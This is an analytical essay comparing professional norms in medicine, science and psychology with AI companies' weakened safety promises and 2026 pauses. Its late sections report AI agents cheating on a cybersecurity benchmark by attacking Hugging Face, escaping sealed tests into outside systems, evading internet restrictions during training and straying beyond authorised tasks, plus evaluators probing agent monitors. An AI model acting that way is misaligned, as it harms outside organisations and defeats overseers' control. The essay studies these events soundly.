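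The largest gap is the lack of a regulator that can close a plant. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* summarises King's view that effective programmes use an outside threat, usually from governments or campaigners, to discipline members, and have impartial people check compliance. A group of AI companies would struggle to provide either by itself, and antitrust law could limit the penalties it imposed, as it did in the chemical industry. The same issue arose after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when a White House commission considered recommending a body like INPO for oil drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation.

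## Doctors and scientists whose norms were tested by the state

The nuclear industry's peer pressure worked partly because a government regulator backed it. But sometimes the government itself wants professionals to break a norm, and it can offer money, status and legal protection to those who help. The fourth premise is that AI developers would keep refusing even then, and that nobody else would take over the work. Doctors and scientists have sometimes kept refusing, but the state usually found someone else to do the work.

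### German medicine after 1933

In February 1933 Alfons Stauder, who chaired both of Germany's leading doctors' associations, wrote in an illustrated weekly that his profession's ethos was to serve everyone who asked for help, rich or poor, whatever their religion or politics. *Ärzte, Gesundheitswesen und Wohlfahrtsstaat* (Moser, 2011) recounts how that changed within weeks. The new Nazi government required doctors to prove "national reliability" and non-Jewish descent before they could treat publicly insured patients. The profession's umbrella association did not protest, and it used its contacts abroad to ask foreign medical associations not to help doctors fleeing Germany find work.

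German doctors also had written rules on human experiments. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* says that Julius Moses, a doctor who campaigned against unethical experiments, drafted guidelines after a tuberculosis vaccination programme in Lübeck killed more than 70 people, mostly infants. The interior ministry issued them in February 1931. According to *The Nuremberg Code*, a critique of the later code, doctors needed a patient's informed and unambiguous consent before trying a new treatment, except in an emergency. They also had to take particular care with anyone under 18 and write a report on each case. *The genesis of informed consent in the context of medical research ethics* says the guidelines formally remained valid until 1945. Yet *Informed consent in human experimentation before the Nuremberg code* (Vollmann and Winau, 1996) reports that after the war, doctors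 accused of atrocities claimed Germany had had no explicit rules on such research.

*The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of why the rules and the ethos failed. Nobody had the job of enforcing the 1931 guidelines. The head of the Reich Health Office cited them in two assessments of clinical trials, but researchers in concentration camps and psychiatric asylums ignored them completely. Some scientists sought out these places because no rules applied there. The gynaecologist Carl Clauberg, for example, asked Heinrich Himmler for permission to research mass sterilisation on prisoners at Auschwitz.

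Medical ethics survived under the Nazis in a narrower form. In 1939, Germany became one of the first countries to make medical ethics a compulsory subject for medical students. The textbook taught that the health of the German people as a whole came first, and that duties such as confidentiality applied only to ethnic Germans whom the regime considered worthy. A doctor could therefore feel loyal to medical ethics while helping to persecute people whom those ethics no longer covered. A similar shift had happened at NASA, where engineers changed their idea of what was safe.

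Doctors also gained a great deal from the regime. In the Weimar years many had faced falling incomes or unemployment. The census of June 1933 counted 5,557 of Germany's 51,527 physicians as Jewish, and expelling them opened up jobs and practices for the rest. According to *The Nazification of German physicians, 1918-1937*, doctors also expected the regime to weaken the insurance bureaucracy they resented. In December 1935 they got a law they had wanted for decades, which recognised medicine as a free profession instead of a trade. As in Freidson's bargain, doctors received privileges in return for good conduct, but the Nazi state decided what good conduct was.

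The Nazi government took over the medical profession's organisations mainly by appointing their leaders. Gerhard Wagner, whom the Nazis put in charge of the medical associations, replaced elections with appointments. The women doctors' association called an extraordinary meeting for 1 May 1933, but Wagner installed a provisional leader before the members could meet, according to Bleker and Eckelmann (2014) in *Der Bund Deutscher Ärztinnen (BDÄ) 1933 bis 1936*. In Vienna, 60% of the College of Physicians' members were of Jewish origin when Germany annexed Austria in 1938. *The College of Physicians in Vienna and its Jewish members* describes how the college restricted these members' rights and billed them for "unpaid membership fees", before its Nazi replacement excluded them altogether.

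Historians disagree about how far doctors were victims of this takeover. *National Socialist transformation of German medicine* describes how members of the Nazi doctors' union broke into the homes of left-wing and Jewish physicians on 1 April 1933 and arrested them. But Hanauske-Abel (1996) argued in *Not a Slippery Slope or Sudden Subversion* that the profession chose its own course that year. He rejected both explanations in his title because each makes the profession a victim of circumstances.

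Party membership partly supports him. Czech and colleagues estimate that 50–65% of German physicians had joined the Nazi Party by 1945, more than in any other academic profession. *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology* cites an older count of about 49%. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* (2012) claims that more than half joined during the Weimar Republic, which is hard to believe because the other figures include everyone who joined by 1945. In any case, people join a ruling party for many reasons, including their careers.

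What happened to doctors who refused is better evidence. From 1933 the law required doctors to report patients with supposedly hereditary diseases, so that special courts could order their sterilisation. Many doctors in private practice did not report them, and Czech and colleagues know of no documented case in which one suffered for it. The state also did not force any psychiatrist to take part in the later programmes to murder patients, and some declined, apparently without consequences. Fear of punishment may therefore have deterred more doctors from refusing than actual punishment would have.

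Their refusals did not stop the killing. In the Aktion T4 programme, about 40 medical experts decided from questionnaires which psychiatric patients would die. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the programme murdered more than 70,000 people in gas chambers. The experts were fewer than one in a thousand of the doctors counted in 1933, but the programme also needed asylum directors to fill in the forms and more than 50 staff at each killing centre.

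The protest that had some effect came from outside the profession. Families and churchmen objected, and in August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the murders in a sermon that circulated widely. Hitler suspended the transports to the gas chambers three weeks later, partly because of the unrest. The killing continued in ordinary institutions, where doctors and nurses murdered about 120,000 patients by starvation, neglect and overdoses, some of them before the suspension.

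After the war, West German medical chambers commissioned a record of the Nuremberg doctors' trial and printed 10,000 copies. According to Moser, they then kept the whole edition locked away. The World Medical Association, which had seen the book, took it as a sign that German doctors were facing their past and admitted them as members.

### The atomic scientists

The scientists who built the atomic bomb knew far more about it than the officials who would decide how to use it, but they had no professional body that could forbid anything. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, advised the US government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Its members included Leo Szilard, who had helped start the bomb project, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. The Franck Report, written mostly by Eugene Rabinowitch, argued that the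 United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long and that using the bomb would set off an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited place first.

Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but had to leave it with an assistant. The government had also asked Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, four senior scientists, for advice. They answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems. Scientists often say this out of modesty, but in this case saying it left the decision entirely to people who had already more or less made it.

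In July, Szilard gathered 70 signatures in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for a petition to President Truman. It asked him to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it a chance to accept them before using atomic weapons. Szilard sent it through official channels, but the army held it until 1 August and Truman never saw it. At Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, Oppenheimer discouraged Edward Teller from circulating the petition.

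The dissenters' colleagues were divided. A poll of 150 scientists in Chicago that July found that 46% favoured a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, a phrase vague enough that some who chose it may have meant something like Hiroshima. Another 15% wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. These views fall well short of a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the scientists didn't agree on a rule or on what they expected of one another.

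The two documents did not affect the bombings. The scientists had more success after the war, when secrecy loosened and they could lobby in public. Their campaign helped persuade Congress to give control of atomic energy to a civilian commission in 1946. They failed to get international control. A State Department committee advised by Oppenheimer and others proposed it the same year, but the Soviet Union rejected the American plan that followed.

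Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project instead of petitioning. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he resigned after learning late in 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for moral reasons. Security officials suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union and had him agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure couldn't encourage anyone else to leave. He later recalled that many colleagues were simply curious whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test, but by then the army needed much less from them.

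Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He probably did more against nuclear weapons after leaving Los Alamos than he could have done by staying, though very few people who resign have a career like his.

Oppenheimer stayed on as an adviser. In 1949 a committee he chaired recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1952 another panel he chaired urged the government not to hold its first test. The government went ahead both times. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether he was a security risk, and its lawyers questioned him about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as well as his past communist associations. The commission voted four to one to take away his clearance.

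Oppenheimer may have lost his clearance for reasons other than his advice. The commission's majority cited his character and associations, and he had admitted lying to security officers. But other scientists could see that his views on the hydrogen bomb had been part of the case, and that a government can end an adviser's influence by taking away his access to secrets. Many physicists afterwards shunned Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer, but they could do nothing to the commission. The US Energy Secretary annulled its decision in 2022, more than fifty years after Oppenheimer's death.

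### The pause on recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists had a much easier task in the 1970s, because no government wanted them to break their norm. They had learned to combine DNA from different species, and some worried that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause disease. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that they discussed the danger at a conference in 1973 and decided to go public. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, an article comparing the ban with later ones on gene editing, one kind gave self-replicating DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins. The other combined self-replicating DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

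In February 1975, scientists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California, where the 2017 AI principles were later developed. They partly lifted the pause and replaced it with graded precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the two basic principles were that researchers should design containment into an experiment from the start and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow.

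Not everyone had welcomed caution. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale complained that precautions would use up grant money and delay progress against cancer. If researchers believed in that mission, he said, ["it behooves us to accept some risk"](#) 

in remarks that *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes. His argument resembles one that AI developers make today, when they point to the diseases that faster progress might cure.

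The pause held anyway, probably for several reasons. It was short, and researchers could expect to resume their work once they had agreed on precautions. Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on public grants, so they had good reason to stay on good terms with the funders. Academic biologists also built their careers by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed that they had done it. Researchers elsewhere had less chance to take advantage of American restraint because the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*).

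Competition soon tested the guidelines. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Genentech, the first company founded on the new technique, had opened in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them.

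AI developers today are more like Genentech than like Berg's colleagues. They are funded by investors and customers, and can profit from a model without publishing how they made it. A pause would also cost them far more than it cost the biologists, since expensive chips lose value while idle. The biologists were also lucky that the dangers they feared did not materialise, and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. If AI becomes more dangerous as it improves, a norm of caution would have to become stricter while breaking it became more profitable.

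Asilomar also offers little evidence about whether professional norms can resist a government. Its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. As Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, states dealt with those weapons in a separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme that used genetic engineering, which the biologists' norm did nothing to prevent.

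### Psychologists and psychiatrists in interrogations

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wanted mental health professionals to help with interrogations. Two former military psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, helped develop, run and monitor the CIA's interrogation programme, according to *The enhanced interrogator*, an article on Mitchell's views. The programme's methods included waterboarding and sleep deprivation. The military also used psychologists and psychiatrists as advisers to interrogators at Guantánamo Bay.

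The two professions' national associations responded differently. In 2005 the American Psychological Association set up a task force, which concluded that psychologists could ethically assist interrogations. *The ethics of interrogation and the American Psychological Association* (Olson, Soldz and Davis, 2008) points out that the task force met only briefly and that the board accepted its report unusually fast for an association known for taking great care over ethics. The task force's nine members included serving military officers and psychologists employed by defence agencies. According to *"Enhanced" interrogation of detainees*, a commentary by clinicians, some members had been in the chain of command when and where abuses occurred.

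The American Psychiatric Association declared in 2006 that no psychiatrist should take part directly in interrogating prisoners. The Pentagon responded that it would try to rely on psychologists instead. The psychologists' association had made it easy to replace one profession with the other. The declaration also did not fully keep psychiatrists out, since the army continued to train some of them for interrogation teams.

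In 2015 David Hoffman, a lawyer hired by the psychologists' association to investigate, explained much of the difference. He concluded that some of the association's officials had worked with the Defense Department to keep the ethics guidelines loose and no stricter than the department's own rules. He thought their main motive was to please the department, which employed many psychologists and had long supported the profession. He found no evidence that the officials knew of the abusive programme, but thought they had deliberately avoided finding out. Several of the people he criticised disputed his report and sued for defamation.

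Psychiatrists had less to gain from the Pentagon, and as doctors they had inherited the medical ethics that grew out of Nuremberg. Either difference might explain why they refused, but we can't tell which mattered more by comparing only two associations.

Ordinary psychologists were more willing to refuse than their leaders. In a 2008 referendum, about 59% of voters chose to bar psychologists from working at detention sites that violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or for human rights. The association's council did not ban participation in national security interrogations until August 2015, a month after Hoffman's report appeared, by a vote of 157 to 1. The military then sharply cut back its use of psychologists at Guantánamo, but by then it needed them far less because the CIA's programme had ended years earlier.

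According to the clinicians' commentary, a ban in 2005 would probably have left the existing programmes unchanged. The case of Mitchell and Jessen supports this view, since the CIA paid their company $81 million and the worst penalty the association could impose was expulsion. But the government used psychologists for legal cover as well as for their skills. Justice Department memos approving the harsh methods relied partly on psychologists' assurances that the methods would cause no lasting mental harm. If the profession had publicly condemned such work, those assurances would have been harder to obtain and less convincing.

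### Doctors and executions

American doctors have a clearer rule about executions, and one group of them faces a serious penalty for breaking it. The rule matters because lethal injection looks like medicine. Oklahoma legislators devised it in the 1970s as a cheaper and perhaps more humane alternative to the electric chair. They consulted two doctors, one of whom later said he had done no research before choosing the drugs. Texas carried out the first execution by lethal injection in 1982, and other states copied the protocol without asking for further medical advice, as *Lethal Injection for Execution* recounts.

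The American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions. In 2006, two anaesthesiologists who had agreed to attend an execution in California withdrew hours beforehand, when they learned that they might have to intervene if the prisoner woke up. The state postponed the execution and has carried out none since, though lawsuits and a later governor's moratorium are much of the reason.

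In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology announced that it could withdraw certification from any member who took part in an execution. Anaesthesiologists can legally practise without the board's certificate, but most hospitals require one, so losing it could end a career. This is a much stronger sanction than anything computing societies can impose. The board is also a private body that does not depend on prison departments for money or members.

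States have gone on executing people without much help from anaesthesiologists. They use paramedics, nurses, technicians and occasionally other doctors, and many have passed laws that keep these people's names secret, so professional boards can't identify which members to punish. When North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to do so. In 2024, Alabama began using nitrogen gas, which doesn't require finding a vein.

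In *Lethal Injection*, the physician Bonchek (2007) opposed the ban on doctors taking part in executions, arguing that their absence had made executions worse. He did not favour the death penalty, but thought that doctors' refusal to help had left the work to inconsistently qualified technicians using outdated drugs. He said an anaesthesiologist could easily propose something more reliable. This is the argument from replacement in its most uncomfortable form, because the prisoner bears the consequences of the doctor's refusal.

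Zivot (2012), in *The absence of cruelty is not the presence of humanness*, replied in effect that doctors have a duty to prevent cruelty only towards their own patients, and that a condemned prisoner is not one. He also denied that medical involvement makes executions more humane. Bonchek is probably right that a skilled doctor could reduce the risk of a painful death in a particular execution. But doctors' help would also make executions look more respectable, and perhaps make them easier to continue. Which effect matters more depends on whether doctors' refusal has any chance of ending executions.

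Drug suppliers may have obstructed executions more than doctors did. The only American manufacturer of thiopental, the anaesthetic in the original protocol, planned to produce it in Italy, but stopped making it in 2011 after Italy demanded a guarantee that nobody would use it in executions. States then had to search for substitutes, and some postponed executions for years. Zivot complained that surgeons' patients also lost a useful drug. A refusal by one irreplaceable supplier can evidently matter more than a refusal by thousands of people the state hardly needs.

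### Why some norms held

Whether a norm held depended more on what the body responsible for it stood to lose by displeasing the government than on its written rules. The German guidelines of 1931 gave way even though they were more detailed than the psychiatrists' statement of 2006, which held. The German associations wanted privileges from the state and soon had leaders whom the state had chosen. The psychologists' association wanted the Pentagon's goodwill, while the anaesthesiologists' board wanted nothing from prisons. An AI company that hopes for large government contracts is closer to the position of the psychologists than to that of the anaesthesiologists.

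Foreign colleagues might help a professional body withstand its own government. Grodin and Annas, in *Physicians and torture*, drew on the history of the Nazi doctors to urge medical and legal organisations to work together across borders. Their proposal makes sense if the foreign organisations are independent and well informed. But the German doctors' association used such contacts against refugees in 1933, so international ties can also spread a corrupted norm.

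Whether a profession's refusal stops the government depends largely on how many of its members the government needs. If a profession has 40,000 members and 99.9% of them refuse, 40 are still available. That is enough to staff executions, and about as many experts as selected victims for Aktion T4. Forty people could not have built the atomic bomb, which took thousands of scientists and engineers. If a large share of them had quit, as Rotblat did in 1944, they could at least have delayed it.

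Developing a frontier model also takes many scarce specialists, so a widely shared refusal among them could seriously slow a government down. Using an existing model takes far fewer people. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, was about how the military could use models the company had already built. Developers therefore have the most leverage before they finish a system, and the Los Alamos scientists who put off the debate until after the test gave up most of theirs. But a system's eventual uses are also hardest to foresee before it is finished.

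These conclusions rest on a few cases that are not a representative sample. Historians study German medicine because it failed so terribly, and AI researchers like to cite Asilomar because it went well. A government that drops a plan because it expects professionals to refuse may leave no record, so famous cases probably make norms look weaker than they are. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any single factor. They are not independent either, since American doctors who refused to join interrogations and executions had learned about Nuremberg in their training.

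## What happened to AI companies' safety promises

Since 2018 OpenAI and Anthropic have published several promises about what they would do if safety and competition conflicted. For each of the best-known promises, the company either weakened it later or gave itself a way out from the start. Yet both companies stopped some of their training after accidents in the summer of 2026, something nobody could have predicted from their record on these promises.

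### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left no time for proper precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to settle the details case by case, but thought a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

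The clause was a promise of low enmity in the terms of the 2013 race model, because OpenAI was saying it would not much mind if a careful rival won. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

By April 2026, Anthropic was the most obvious rival for OpenAI to assist, and it was taking OpenAI's customers. DT Next's *High-wire act* put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at over $30 billion and OpenAI's at $24 billion, and described OpenAI dropping side projects as it prepared to go public. That month, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles for the company without mentioning the clause about assisting a rival.

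Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion may be too strong, because Altman did not withdraw the Charter and it was still on OpenAI's website in June. But Altman gave no reason for leaving the clause out, although he promised in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The closest he came to replacing it was to say that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

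A post on Altman's blog that month suggests a reason. Desmarais reports that Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has little reason to help any single project finish first, even a careful one.

The clause probably never required OpenAI to give anything up. OpenAI alone would have decided whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to success, and it never announced that any rival met both conditions.

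### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work. Less than a year later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* reports that he also complained that his team had not received the promised computing power.

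The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that in August 2024 Altman reaffirmed the pledge as a commitment to devote at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to safety measures. The original pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the pledged share would fall from 20% to 2%. The new version grows with the company, but "safety measures" can include work that customers want anyway, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting them. Without a public breakdown of how OpenAI uses its computing power, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept either version.

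The teams that took over parts of Superalignment's work did not last long. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. In July 2026 the company put all its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that the change would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

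The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, as part of streamlining before the share sale. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this but does not dispute that separate senior staff now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. Chen's argument is reasonable, because specialists who work alongside engineers can notice problems early. But this arrangement may also leave them as dependent as NASA's safety engineers were on managers who want to launch.

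### A promise with a condition

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

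The clause is based on the replacement effect. If a rival's model already helps people build weapons, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm and still drive customers away. The clause also makes OpenAI a conditional follower in Bicchieri's sense, and it is more honest than an absolute promise that the company would break under pressure.

The clause's weakness is that the least careful company can lower everyone else's standards. Two companies that both follow the clause can't lower each other's standards, since neither may fall to the other's level. But if a third company has almost no safeguards, both could weaken theirs until they were only slightly better. The condition about overall risk limits this, though OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

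OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far. In August 2026 it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the framework's critical threshold. The Next Web could not establish who made that decision, or whether it was related to the changes to the Preparedness team a few weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the strongest wording of the four promises. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched more dangerous capabilities with stricter safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's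 RSP v3.0* that the old policy required whatever safeguards would keep risk at an acceptable level.

Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new wording, under which the company will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

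Anthropic's wording lets a company act much like the leading team in the 2013 race model, which is only as careful as its lead allows. It would do very little as a rule for the whole industry, since at most one company can be well ahead of all the others. If every frontier developer adopted it and the race was close, none would have to delay.

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone is pointless when everyone else is racing ahead. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was drawing on more than two years' experience and promised to keep what had worked and be more open about how it makes decisions. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the Effective Altruism Forum that the policy had always allowed the company to revise it. Earlier versions had stated that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers were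 not keeping similar ones.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic's staff had not described the policy this way. He had suspected the company of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He wrote that employees assured him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy was different, that it bound the company "to a mast", and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

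Both can be right, since the policy contained a way out and employees still told outsiders that it was binding. What employees told outsiders matters more for a norm, because a norm depends on what people expect of each other. Anthropic may have kept to the text, but after February 2026 its rivals and its own staff have less reason to rely on the next such promise from any company.

An earlier, smaller warning came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. In 2023 the company had committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 by the release but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had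 explained the change only in a marked-up PDF.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists among the old policy's successes that it led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and that California and New York then put the idea of a framework into law. He counts among its failures that it created no agreement about how dangerous particular models were. He also thinks Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient and has now basically given up on hard commitments.

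This influence counts against the claim that acting alone is pointless. Some of the rivals that copied Anthropic's framework might also have paused if the company had, though copying a document is far easier than stopping work. Rivals may now copy the weaker version too. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. He told Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

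### The accidents and pauses of 2026

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' real systems.

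These were not isolated events at OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were attacks, and the number comes from OpenAI's own records. California also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escapes before July. Proof that staff had come to accept those signs would be the evidence of normalisation that Barkett and colleagues lacked.

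Both companies then held back:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also postponed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.
- Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.
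- In September one of OpenAI's agents got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.
- At the end of September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship model. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

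Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Nobody outside the company can check how much the pause hurt its competitive position, but these decisions are still the best evidence so far for the second premise, that a safety norm governs what developers do when following it hurts their business.

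They also show that written promises predicted behaviour poorly. Anthropic paused some of its training only six months after dropping its pledge to pause. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and the two companies' August pauses came close together, so neither had to let its closest rival get ahead for long. The pauses therefore provide much less evidence about the third premise, that the norm survives competition from rivals who lack it.

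### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development of advanced models. Researchers had left his company and warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within each company, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman quickly endorsed the idea and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

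An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing, nearly employee-level access to a company's models and records. Under all four earlier promises, each company judged for itself whether it was keeping them, a weakness that embedded evaluators could address.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

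OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer second assessment intended for early 2027. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

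| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Excluded | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | The company's Slack messages, and anything outside the agreed scope |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Particular technical questions |
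| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Apollo can publish two reports, with redactions. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic came much closer to keeping its promises. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. It compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, since a bank can't choose its regulator or tell the inspectors to leave.

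The other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, works with Anthropic on tests of its models, and Anthropic pays it directly. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, which creates the kind of conflict of interest that weakened Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

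OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that the agreements are for short pilots and give evaluators far less access than employees have. None of the assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed in October saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

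OpenAI wrote only that the agreements supported its commitments under the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* overstated this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. By linking the agreements to the accord, OpenAI could say it was keeping a promise without mentioning the stronger one that Altman had made two weeks before the accord.

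By December evaluators had published some useful work, but some of it was of a kind they had done before. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one in October and one in November, but it had done similar reviews before it had embedded staff. Anthropic had shown METR five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the February report. In October METR also published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents.

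The four new OpenAI assessments will take longer. The Geek's Russian report *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* noted in November that Apollo's four-month project still had no known start date, so it can't end before mid-March 2027. Until then, nobody can know how OpenAI will respond to an unfavourable finding.

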